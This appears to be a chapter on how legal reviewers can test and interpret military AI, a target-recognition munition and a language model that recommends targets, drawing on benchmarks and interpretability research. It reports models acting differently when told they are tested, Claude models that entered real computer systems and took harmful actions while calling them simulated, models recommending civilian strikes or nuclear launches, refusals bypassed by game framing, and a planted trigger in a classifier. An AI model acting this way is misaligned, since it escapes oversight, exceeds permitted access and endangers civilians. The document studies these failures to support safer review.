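A ministry can reduce the testing that System A needs by forbidding its use in most conditions. Suppose that testers distinguish six kinds of terrain, four seasons, six levels of light, five kinds of weather, ten kinds of civilian vehicle and four kinds of camouflage. With 28,800 combinations, 300 clean passes in each would require more than eight million flights. If the ministry restricts the munition to desert in summer, two levels of light, two kinds of weather and areas where only five kinds of civilian vehicle are common, 80 combinations remain, which would need 24,000 passes. This is still a long programme, but testers could run part of it in a validated simulator. They need fewer passes if they have good reason to think that each condition affects the classifier independently of the others, though they often cannot assume this with a learned model.

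Limiting the area also raises the base rate of lawful targets. In the earlier example, 1 vehicle in 200 was a lawful target, and 32 per cent of flagged vehicles were targets. If the officer may choose only areas where at least 1 vehicle in 5 is a lawful target, the share of flagged vehicles that are targets rises to 96 per cent with the same classifier. A time limit helps to keep that share high because traffic, light and the enemy's position have less time to change after launch. Forty minutes may be short enough on a desert track but too long beside a main road.

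The loss of the Tornado in 2003 shows why it helps to limit the type of target. The Patriot computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they were based on the many models available worldwide, and the Tornado's flight profile met them as it descended towards its base in Kuwait. The British board of inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The board also listed other causes, including a fault in the Tornado's identification equipment and the battery's poor communications, so tighter criteria alone might not have been enough. If the enemy in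 the area has only tracked armoured vehicles, System A's targets could similarly be limited to exclude wheeled ones, which are easier to confuse with lorries.

Engineers can check some of these limits much more thoroughly than they can check the classifier. Software that stops the munition from diving outside a boundary only has to compare two positions, and engineers can examine all of its rules. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook recommends runtime assurance, in which a monitor of this kind restrains a more complicated system while it operates. If the boundary works, a classifier error cannot send the munition into a neighboring town. Testers still have to find out what happens when an enemy jams the satellite signals the munition uses to calculate its position.

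An area limit also depends on people knowing what is inside the area. The Swedish drone in the trial Amir describes relied on a map drawn by people, and maps go out of date. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, a cruise missile struck a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 168 people. The school stood beside a naval installation and had once been within its perimeter. While an official explanation was still pending, Air Force Times cited sources briefed on preliminary findings who said that American forces had drawn up the coordinates from outdated intelligence. If this account is right, no test of a target-recognition model would have prevented the strike. A reviewer who relies on an area limit should therefore require a recent check of what is inside the area.

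With enough test evidence, a reviewer might approve System A for daytime use in summer against tracked armoured vehicles, over desert the army has recently surveyed, for up to forty minutes after launch. The approval would cover only the exact model the ministry tested. Each additional limit makes the test evidence easier to rely on but leaves fewer uses for the weapon, until its range of operations is too narrow to pass the German test.

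## What testing can show about general-purpose models

Nobody can list the conditions in which an army will use System B, the language model that recommends targets, as engineers can for System A. The Pentagon's test manual does not yet cover such models, but researchers have used their own methods to test them on military decisions. A reviewer can use the results if the limits of each test are clear.

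### Why System B is harder to test

System B accepts any text, so a headquarters can give it a garbled intercept, a patrol report full of slang or a question that nobody foresaw. Two messages that differ by a single word, such as "not", can describe opposite situations, so testers cannot assume that similar inputs should produce similar outputs.

The expected use of a general-purpose model also has few firm limits. Maven began as a tool for analysing video, but operators experimenting with it turned it to targeting (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025, *Designing Lawful Military AI*). Such changes in use are easier with software that accepts free text. An officer who uses System B to list targets can also ask it to estimate civilian deaths without anyone altering the program, and tests of target lists provide little evidence of how good those estimates are.

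Testers also need to know the right answer to judge a system's output. Engineers know what every vehicle on a test range is, but if System B reports that a certain man commands a mortar team, nobody may ever find out whether that was true. Testers can invent cases with known answers or use old cases that investigators later settled, but those may be clearer than most.

Finally, a test of the model alone leaves out the officer, who is half of the system.

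### From a task to a score

Evaluators first choose tasks, often using a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built one from 136 episodes in wars since 1945. They removed the names of countries and places, added legal difficulties such as human shields, and asked nine models for a course of action. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, gave a lawful recommendation in 92 per cent of cases where a legal constraint applied. Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, did so in 31 per cent. Disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of all violations, and attacks on protected sites another 27 per cent.

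Neither score is an error rate for System B. The researchers built legal dilemmas into the episodes, so violations were probably more likely than in ordinary message traffic. The tasks also differ. In WARBENCH, a model reads a clear account of a battle and proposes a plan, whereas System B has to work out from hundreds of fragmentary reports which building the mortar team is using. A model could apply the rule protecting hospitals every time it reads the word "hospital" and still fail to recognize that the coordinates in a report are those of a hospital.

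A benchmark may also measure memory. If a model's training text included a history of the battle, the model could be partly recalling a good plan. Li and colleagues discarded episodes that models seemed to have memorised, but their more rigorous check needs technical data that only the open models provide.

The next step is to write the prompt, the text that tells the model what to do. A weak prompt can hide an ability. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that several of nine models refused when asked directly about using a nuclear weapon, but all nine answered when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic board game. A tester who had stopped at the refusals might have reported that these models do not recommend nuclear strikes.

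Refusals are also a poor guide to lawfulness. In WARBENCH, GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18 per cent of the scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8 per cent, yet Claude had the better legal score. The three commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any scenario set in the former Soviet region, where the violence was comparable.

Evaluators must also decide how much computation a model may use for each answer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) allows 16,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per call in its main tests, the level at which accuracy on one very hard exam reportedly peaks. A headquarters in a hurry might allow far less. In WARBENCH, turning on explicit reasoning raised five models' legal scores by an average of 3.8 percentage points. For a legal review, testers should therefore use the prompt and settings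 that officers will have, then separately try other prompts to find the best and worst results.

Scoring the answers takes more judgement than noting whether a munition dived. For WARBENCH, three experts in military law turned legal principles into checklists, and three language models applied the checklists to each answer. On a sample of 27 scenarios, models using the checklists agreed with human experts 89 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent without them. The remaining 11 per cent disagreement is larger than the seven-point spread among the three best models, so their ranking is uncertain even if majority voting removed some of the error. The three judges were also among the nine models being scored.

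### The same question, asked five times

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so one prompt can produce several different answers. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) ran 9,514 prompts about nuclear policy five times on each of eight models, shuffling the order of the multiple-choice options every time. On questions about how far to escalate a crisis, all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of prompts, and at least four agreed for 67 per cent.

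These figures can be compared with a simple case. Suppose a model gave its favourite answer with the same probability $q$ on every prompt. The chance that all five runs produced it would be $q^5$, and the chance that at least four did would be

$$q^5 + 5q^4(1-q)$$

With $q = 0.85$, the results are 44 and 84 per cent. The first is close to what Jensen and colleagues observed, but the second is much too high. The model must therefore answer some prompts nearly the same way every time and others erratically. A reviewer of System B would want to know which kinds of report get erratic answers, because an officer sees only one run and cannot tell whether another would have produced a different list.

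Single questions can also miss failures that appear over a long exchange. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 simulated crises among six invented countries. In each crisis, one model controlled all six countries. Each country could take up to three actions in each of 14 turns, from a menu that included strikes on a refugee camp and a hospital. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.5 strikes on civilian targets per run. That may be only about 1.4 per cent of its actions, since a run allowed up to 252, but two-thirds of its runs contained at least one such strike. So did about a third of GPT-4o's runs and a sixth of Gemini-2.5's. The expected civilian deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from 16.5 early in the crises to 27.7 late in them.

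All three models are now old, and listing a hospital as an option on a menu can prompt a choice that might never come up in a real planning tool. But a low failure rate per recommendation can still mean frequent failures in any system that produces many recommendations. If System B generates two hundred a day, it could fail on most days.

### When the wording changes the answer

In Touchent's game, the model advises a country that has nuclear weapons against one that has none. In one version, the country is already winning and has no need to launch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 per cent of 30 runs in English and in none of the runs in Japanese. When the two sides were evenly matched, the rate was 93 per cent in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. Five of the nine models showed no such difference, mostly because they recommended a launch nearly every time in any language.

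A smaller change had almost as large an effect. Touchent added an instruction to the English prompt telling Claude Sonnet to do all its analysis in English, which one would expect to make no difference. In the version where the country was already winning, the launch rate rose from 40 to 93 per cent. These rates show that a model's answers can change greatly when the strategic facts stay the same. They do not predict what the model would advise a real government, because the game rewards launching and never mentions civilians.

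A model's advice can reasonably vary with some details of the scenario. Jensen and colleagues found that seven of the eight models they tested chose nuclear threats or strikes most often when advising North Korea, and they point out that different advice for different states may be strategically sound. But a recommendation to strike a building should not depend on whether the model is given the patrol report before or after the intercept.

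Testers can detect some errors even when they don't know the right answers. They can reorder, translate or reword a set of reports without changing any facts, then count how often the model's target list changes. If two lists contradict each other, at least one is wrong.

Testers can also change the facts in a scenario. When Li and colleagues deleted 40 per cent of the sentences in their scenarios, the quality of Claude Opus 4.6's decisions, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.84 to 0.74. When they instead replaced 40 per cent of the facts with conflicting reports, quality fell to 0.48. The models tended to follow one report and ignore the contradiction. This is worrying for System B, because intelligence reports often conflict and an enemy can plant false ones.

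### Models that recognise a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves in a test as it will in use. This assumption is less reliable for a language model than for an image classifier, because a language model can often distinguish a test from actual use.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could distinguish tests from real use, using records of 746 earlier sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The score was the chance that a model would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest commercial model in each family did best. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues reported scores of up to 0.83 overall for nine earlier models, and up to 0.95 on records of models acting as agents. Some of the apparent skill may come from writing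 style, since ratings of real-use records varied noticeably with which model had produced them. The records also came from public chat and coding sessions, which may not resemble a military headquarters' message traffic.

*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) examined whether models answer differently when told they are being tested, rather than whether they can recognise a test when asked. Twenty models rated their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100 in 32 scenarios, which varied the chance of success, domestic support, civilian and military casualties, and economic cost. Each model rated every scenario ten times as written and ten times with one extra sentence at the start, "You are tested for alignment with human values". Across all 12,800 ratings, the added sentence cut average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3. Every model's average fell,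 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's fell from 26.8 to almost zero.

The sentence also changed which facts mattered. Without it, the chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian casualties had the largest influence on 12, mainly because success and domestic support counted for less. The weight of civilian deaths did not clearly increase overall. A reviewer who tested System B with such a sentence in the prompt would misjudge both how aggressive its recommendations are and which cues influence them.

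However, the sentence names the values under test, so it may work partly as a hint about the desired answer. Chupilkin's design cannot separate the two effects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites contrary evidence from Knecht and colleagues, who found that remarking on being tested has little effect on what reasoning models do. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

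On this evidence, a reviewer can still learn something about a model's behaviour in use from its behaviour in tests, but should not assume that the two match. Testers can measure part of the gap by running the same cases with and without signs of a test. They could also run System B on a headquarters' live messages without showing its lists to the officers choosing targets, and compare the results later. The model would receive the same inputs as in use, so the inputs would contain no signs of a test. However, the trial would cover only the messages sent while it ran, and peacetime messages may be a poor guide to wartime ones.

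### When the simulation was real

A model may also be told that it is in a simulation when its actions affect real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The prompts described a fictional exercise and stated that the models had no internet access. A configuration error had left them connected to the internet, and the systems they entered were real.

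Some of the models repeatedly described their surroundings as simulated. Anthropic at first accepted this as the explanation for their behaviour, but later concluded that their reasoning was biased because they had discounted considerable evidence that the systems were real. Its audits before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted limits.

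Anthropic then built a simulated version of these conditions and ran it 150 times. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious case, took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 and 33 per cent for two newer models. In every harmful run, the model treated the situation as fake in some way in its written reasoning, this time correctly. The replication therefore cannot show what the models would do if they believed the situation was real. The test software also tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates.

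In another case, the model's behaviour depended more on the details of its instructions than on evidence that its target was real. Anthropic replayed moments when Claude Opus 4.7 had targeted a real company's website. Adding evidence that the company was real made no difference, and the model still engaged the site about two-thirds of the time. A notice that access was not permitted cut this to 23 per cent, and an explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero.

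Armies train with invented enemies and simulated messages, and they may use System B in an exercise one day and in real operations the next. The models in Chupilkin's study became more cautious when told of a test, while Claude models took harmful actions in settings they described as simulated. Adding a fixed safety margin to the test results cannot correct for both effects. Testers need to check whether System B's recommendations change when signs of an exercise are clear, absent or contradictory.

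### The officer who reads the list

Suppose System B makes $N$ recommendations a day, a fraction $e$ of them are wrong, and officers accept a fraction $a$ of the wrong ones. The number of wrong targets accepted each day is

$$N \times e \times a$$

With 200 recommendations, 5 per cent of them wrong, and officers who miss one error in five, the result is 2 a day. Now suppose a better model is wrong only 2 per cent of the time, but officers come to trust it and miss three errors in five. The result is 2.4. These figures are invented, but the mechanism is plausible. Earlier research found that people make more errors of over-reliance with an aid that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

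Researchers studied 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, and 702 young members of the public from nine countries who had university experience. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. Most then received advice, labelled as coming from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they told participants that its source had been tested extensively or was still being tested.

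Cadets changed their answers roughly 40 per cent less often than the public. They responded almost the same way to advice from an algorithm as from a person, but switched nearly twice as often when told that the source had been extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, but it could also be a warning for reviewers. In the experiment, the "extensively tested" label carried no information about whether the advice was right, yet it made cadets more willing to follow it. A ministry's announcement that System B has passed its legal review might have the same effect on officers.

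The comparison between the groups is less reliable. Cadets had been right in 77 per cent of practice rounds and the public in 52 per cent, and people who already have the right answer have less reason to change it. The groups also took part at different times, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The aid gave only an identification, whereas System B supplies a fluent argument.

People can trust an adviser without following its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a charitable donation with a chatbot or another person, or had no discussion. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the groups. This finding may not apply to military decisions, because people have their own views about charity, while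 an officer reading a summary of forty intercepts may have no independent view of the target.

Officers can also err by rejecting good advice. The USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it. Testers should therefore measure both kinds of error. In an exercise, they could plant false entries among System B's recommendations, give officers the three minutes per entry they will have in practice, and count how many false entries they accept and how many sound ones they reject. The pace matters because these tools can replace most of the staff who used to do the checking. Twenty people using Maven in an American corps reportedly matched the performance of a targeting cell in Iraq that had needed more than two thousand.

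### Showing an ability and ruling out a failure

A few successes can show that a model has an ability. If System B finds a hidden command post in several sets of scattered messages, luck is an unlikely explanation, and it matters little that testers chose the cases or spent a week improving the prompt. If it finds nothing, the reason may be a poor prompt rather than a lack of ability.

Ruling out a failure is much harder than showing that it can happen. One recommendation to strike a hospital is enough to show that the failure is possible. After a thousand lawful recommendations, testers know only that it did not happen in those cases, with those prompts. They can use failure-free trials of System A to calculate an upper bound on its failure rate, but only if the test cases represent expected use. Testers can meet this condition for a narrow part of System B's work, such as checking coordinates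 in archived reports against a register of hospitals. They cannot meet it for System B as a whole, because there is no defined population of everything an officer might ask from which to draw a sample.

A very large record does not solve the problem either. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar incidents and found only the four. In the simulation of the conditions behind them, one of the models misbehaved in four runs out of five. The failure was rare in the record because the conditions that produced it were rare. Anthropic says that building evaluations that represent how a model behaves in deployment is an open research problem.

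Manufacturers and reviewers will therefore tend to need different results from the same tests. A manufacturer can support the case for buying System B by showing that it can identify lawful targets. A reviewer needs evidence about unlawful recommendations, so the most useful results are the failures, because they justify specific restrictions.

### The five questions for System B

Testing can partly show what System B does and which cues it responds to. Testers can change one fact at a time, as Chupilkin did, to find out which facts change its recommendations, provided they check that the pattern holds when signs of a test are removed. The justification System B writes for each target cannot replace these tests.

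Testers can measure how often a general-purpose model errs only on a defined task with known right answers, a fixed prompt and repeated runs. A ministry could obtain a useful error rate for matching names across two databases, but no single rate would cover everything officers might ask the model to do. Testing has already shown that some models can become unreliable when reports conflict or the language changes, but it cannot establish that all such conditions have been found.

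Testing could help most in showing whether users can anticipate and limit the effects, because an exercise with planted errors measures the officers and the model together. The published evidence is limited because the West Point experiment used cadets, aircraft silhouettes and an aid that gave no supporting arguments.

Test scores cannot show whether the system in use is the one that was reviewed. As with System A, they apply only to the version tested. For a language model, they are also limited to the prompt and settings used in the test. Chupilkin warns that companies can change the models they host without notice.

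## What a model's internal workings could tell a reviewer

A test programme shows a reviewer what a model did, but not why. Interpretability researchers try to explain why by examining the internal computations that produce a model's behaviour. Buchan gives a legal reason for wanting such an explanation.

### Whether a good record could be luck

His luck argument has three premises: developers cannot always explain neural networks, a system built on one may still test very well, and success without a sound technical explanation may be luck. Experts who can offer only a test record have therefore not yet shown that the weapon will comply with the law in use. The argument applies to both System A and System B, because the learned model in each is a neural network.

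If "luck" means a fortunate run of trials, enough passes without an error make it very unlikely. The argument is stronger if "luck" means that the system was right for a reason that happened to hold during the trial. For example, every tank on the range may have stood on churned ground, and the system may have recognized the ground instead of the tanks. More passes over the same range would not expose this problem. But in this second sense, the argument also depends on the army using the weapon in conditions the trial did not sample.

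An obvious objection is that drug regulators require good evidence from trials that a medicine works and is acceptably safe, but do not insist on a known mechanism. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane did not show until 1971 that it works by blocking the production of prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation. If trial results are enough for a medicine that millions of people will take, it is not obvious why they should not be enough for a munition.

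The usual reply is that nobody can sample next year's war in the way that a drug trial samples the population doctors will treat, or a similar one. Human bodies will work in much the same way next year, but the terrain and vehicles may be different, and the enemy will try to change what the sensor sees. Bacteria also become resistant to drugs, but through blind evolution, whereas an enemy can search for a weakness on purpose.

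This reply only weakens the comparison, because doctors also treat people whom trials often leave out, such as pregnant women and the very old. Regulators manage that risk with warnings, restrictions and reports of side effects, and a ministry could do something similar. How much a reviewer needs an explanation therefore depends on how far the conditions of use may differ from those of the trial. If the ministry restricts System A to a recently surveyed desert in summer, the reviewer can rely mostly on test results. An explanation would be much more useful for System B, because nobody can list everything officers will ask it. The Lieber Institute post's warning that reliability may be impossible to assess without an explanation seems too strong for System A in that desert, but about right for System B.

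### A classifier that learned the mud

Suppose that most of the armoured vehicles in System A's training images stood on mud, while most of the cars and lorries stood on roads. In a greatly simplified version of the classifier, the score might be

$$s = 0.6v + 0.5m$$

where $v$ measures how much the object looks like an armoured vehicle and $m$ measures how muddy the ground around it is, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The munition dives when $s$ exceeds 0.8.

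| Object | $v$ | $m$ | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank on churned ground | 1.0 | 1 | 1.10 | Dives |
| Lorry on a road | 0.3 | 0 | 0.18 | Flies on |
| Tank on dry sand | 1.0 | 0 | 0.60 | Flies on |
| Tractor in a ploughed field | 0.6 | 1 | 0.86 | Dives |

A munition that identified tanks by the churned ground around them would make no mistakes in a test where the tanks were parked on churned ground and the civilian vehicles on tarmac. In use, it would miss tanks in the desert, which wastes the weapon, and attack farmers in ploughed fields.

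Something similar has happened with radar images. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) studied MSTAR, a public collection that researchers have used for more than 25 years to test software that recognises military vehicles. A modern network identified which of ten vehicle types was shown in 99.1 per cent of test images. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, leaving only a narrow frame of ground, and trained the network again. It was still right 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. This was possible because different vehicle types were imaged on different ground, as *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) explains.

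The 73.3 per cent shows that a network could use the ground, but not that the original network did. Shaya's results on a newer collection, with 40 types of civilian vehicle, are better evidence that a network does rely on the background. A network trained on two plain scenes scored 96.8 per cent on new images from those scenes, but only 22.8 per cent in three cluttered ones. When Shaya hid the background in both training and testing, accuracy in the cluttered scenes rose to 30.8 per cent. The background had therefore caused some of the loss in accuracy, but most of it must have had other causes.

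Shaya also tried a network that other developers had first trained on about 180,000 radar images. It was about as accurate as the original network on complete images from familiar scenes, but 4 to 6 percentage points more accurate when only the ground was visible. A reviewer who saw only the scores on those complete images would have thought the two networks equivalent.

These were all tests of behaviour, and they took fairly little effort. Shaya knew to run them because researchers had been warning about the background in MSTAR since 2004. The case for looking inside a network is strongest when nobody yet suspects that the background is a problem.

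### Saliency maps

A saliency map colours an image according to how much each part influenced the model's output. The simplest kind calculates, for each pixel $x_i$,

$$\left|\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

which is how fast the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, estimates the influence of larger regions. An engineer examining System A would hope to see the turret light up, and would worry if the ground did.

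Saliency maps have exposed this fault. Shaya describes earlier work that applied Grad-CAM to a radar classifier with 97.6 per cent accuracy and found that the classifier relied on the ground for six of the ten vehicle types.

But a convincing saliency map may have little to do with the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced two tests, one that replaces the network's learned values with random numbers and one that trains the network on randomly assigned labels. A map that explains what the network has learned should change a great deal in both cases. Simple gradients and Grad-CAM passed, while guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed. If a method draws a neat outline of a tank even when the network has learned nothing about tanks, it would reassure a reviewer for no good reason.

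*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the original results depended on the task. Guided backpropagation passed its modified test, which used images containing several objects. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended the tests to models that locate objects within a larger scene, as System A must, and reported good results for one such detector, EfficientDet-D0. A reviewer shown a saliency map should therefore ask which method produced it and whether that method passed such tests on the model under review.

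Even a saliency map that passes these tests may not help someone who does not know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, built models that relied on misleading cues and tested whether three kinds of explanation would reveal the cues to a user who had not been told about them. The explanations were ineffective, especially for cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Saliency methods could also indicate reliance on a misleading cue in models that did not use one. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about some methods. It evaluates them by comparing explanations of models that use a misleading cue with explanations of models that do not. That is a sensible way to choose a method in a laboratory, but a ministry that has bought one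 classifier has no version known to be free of misleading cues to compare it with.

Mud is visible, but it lies under and around a tank's tracks, so a coarse map would probably show one bright patch covering both. An engineer who expects the classifier to recognise tracks could see nothing wrong with that patch.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

As a network processes an image, each layer represents the image as a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that engineers train to detect a chosen concept in one such list, $h$. To detect mud, they would collect images with and without it, record the activations for each, and find weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that make $w \cdot h + b$ large when mud is present.

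If the probe works on new images, the network's activations carry information about mud. But the network may not use that information to compute its score. A classifier whose score was just $0.9v$ could pass the same probe test as the faulty one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists among the field's difficulties that probes detect correlations, not causes. Someone also has to think of mud before a probe can test for it.

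Probes seem more useful as alarms. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained simple probes to detect harmful intent in requests to a language model. The probes were nearly perfect, even on requests disguised in ways that were not in their training examples. A ministry might train a similar probe to warn officers when System B's source reports conflict, since conflicting reports greatly reduced the quality of models' decisions in the WARBENCH tests. The ministry would need to test this alarm separately on military messages.

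Sparse autoencoders are meant to reveal concepts that nobody chose beforehand. Engineers train one to rebuild each list of activations from a small number of parts:

$$h \approx b + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Each $d_j$ is a fixed pattern of activations from a large dictionary, and $z_j$ is the strength of that pattern for the current input. For any one image, nearly all the $z_j$ are zero. Researchers call these patterns features and name each one by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. If one feature of System A's classifier responded to churned ground and was active for most images of tanks, engineers could discover the mud even if they had not suspected it.

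Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that sparse autoencoders are good for this kind of discovery, and that the disappointing results come from tasks in which researchers already knew which concept they wanted. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) describes a related method that automates the search in image models. The method looks for features that a model relies on to recognise a class but that seldom appear with the class in unbiased images. It found that one widely used type of model associated graffiti with freight cars and bird feeders with hummingbirds. Engineers would need pictures of tanks on many kinds of ground to find the mud in the same way. They may not have them, since a developer with plenty of such pictures would probably have trained the classifier on them.

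Smith and colleagues also found sparse autoencoders helpful for discovering misleading cues. Their harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, and the autoencoder's features revealed that these differed in formatting details, such as whether a request ended in a bracket. The researchers thought they could plausibly have found the problem by other means with more time. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used simpler methods to match the autoencoders' success at finding such cues.

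Kantamneni and colleagues used probes built on sparse autoencoder features to detect 113 properties of text from two language models' activations, with mostly negative results. In ordinary conditions, adding these probes to a standard set of methods slightly reduced average performance. The probes also often did worse than a simple baseline when the test data differed from the training data, for instance in language, and this situation matters most in a weapons review. Smith and colleagues had similar results and gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

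The features also may not match what a model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations from 3,200 known features to count how many the autoencoders recovered. Four leading designs each accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the best recovered 43 per cent. Almost all the recovered features were common ones.

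Korznikov and colleagues then used real language models to compare fully trained autoencoders with versions that had some parts fixed at random values or kept close to them. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model's behaviour. High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own concepts.

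Rare features missing from the dictionary are a particular problem for a legal reviewer. Tanks and lorries would be common in System A's training images, while a red cross on an ambulance or a crew waving a white flag might appear a few times or never. A dictionary could account for most of the classifier's activity and still have no feature for either.

### Changing a feature and tracing its effects

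A feature that responds clearly to mud may still have no influence on the model's output. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of an aircraft-recognition model, points out that a coherent set of example images does not show that a feature affects what the model does.

Engineers can test this by feeding in a picture of a tank on mud, changing the strength of the mud feature from $z_j$ to zero partway through the computation, and letting the network finish. In the simplified classifier, the tank's score would fall from 1.10 to 0.60 and the tractor's from 0.86 to 0.36. Both would drop below the threshold, which would be much better evidence that mud matters than a bright patch on a map.

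However, an intervention can overstate or understate how much a model normally relies on a feature. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, distinguishes a useful feature from a faithful explanation, which identifies the computations the model actually uses. It describes a case in which an edit changed a model's answer by activating a normally dormant part of the network. The opposite error occurs when a network has two routes for the same information. If one feature responds to mud and another to the ruts that tanks leave in it, removing either may change little even though the classifier relies on both.

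The safest way to confirm the finding is to return to the range and fly the munition over a tractor, first in a muddy field and then on gravel. If it dives only in the field, the reviewer no longer depends on the autoencoder being right, because its output was used only to choose the test.

For language models, researchers have combined features and interventions into a more ambitious method. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced parts of a model with components made of more interpretable features. For a single prompt, they then drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how the active features influenced one another and the output. The strength of the link from a feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is

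$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active the first feature is and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of the connection. If the mud classifier had such a graph, the link from mud to the score for a tank on churned ground would be $1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$.

In one of their examples, the prompt contains the invented name "The National Digital Analytics Group" and the first letter of its acronym, and the model completes the acronym with "DAG". Three main paths in the graph run from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their initial letters. The researchers checked their graphs by strengthening or weakening features in the original model, and the effects generally matched the graphs, with some deviations.

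An attribution graph for System B might show whether the patrol report cited in a justification influenced the recommendation, which the justification itself cannot establish. But the method leaves much of a model's behaviour unexplained. It relies on a replacement model that stands in for the original. In the researchers' tests on an 18-layer model, the largest replacement chose the same next word fragment as the original for 50 per cent of prompts, after they had excluded prompts that the original answered wrongly or with high confidence. This figure measures how often the outputs agree, not how much of the model is understood. When studying a single prompt, the researchers add corrections that make the outputs match exactly, but these corrections are unexplained, and the two models may still reach the same output in different ways.

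The graphs are also large. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of a graph's nodes and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by only a fifth, but it often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links. The examples are short prompts, whereas System B may have to read forty intercepts.

Attribution graphs also do not fully explain attention, the mechanism by which a language model moves information from one part of a text to another. They show what information the model moved, but not why. When System B relies on one intercept and passes over another that contradicts it, the graph will probably omit the reason.

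### Why a faithful explanation may not be enough

The luck argument requires an explanation to be complete as well as faithful. Suppose that System A also has the kind of roof-symbol trigger that tampering could plant, so that its real score is

$$s = 0.6v + 0.5m + 0.9q$$

where $q$ is 1 if the symbol is present and 0 otherwise. If no test image contains the symbol, an explanation that mentions only shape and mud will account perfectly for every score in the trial. Everything in it will be true, and the munition will still dive on any lorry that carries the symbol.

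Researchers have no accepted way to measure whether an explanation is faithful to the model or how much it leaves out, according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field. The review also finds that the methods remain largely limited to small or simplified models. The open problems that Sharkey and colleagues list include how to divide a network into meaningful parts, how to validate an explanation and how to predict what a model will do in new situations, which is what a weapons reviewer wants to know.

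Some researchers have lowered their aims accordingly. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, explains that his team at Google DeepMind no longer tries to understand models completely, and instead works on narrower tasks whose results it can check on current models. This may suit reviewers, who can use a tool that finds some faults even if it cannot explain the whole system. But if Buchan's "sound technical explanation" means a complete one, experts cannot currently provide it for a large neural network. Reviewers would then normally rely on the fallbacks Buchan describes, such as stable surroundings or direct human control.

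### Searching for planted flaws

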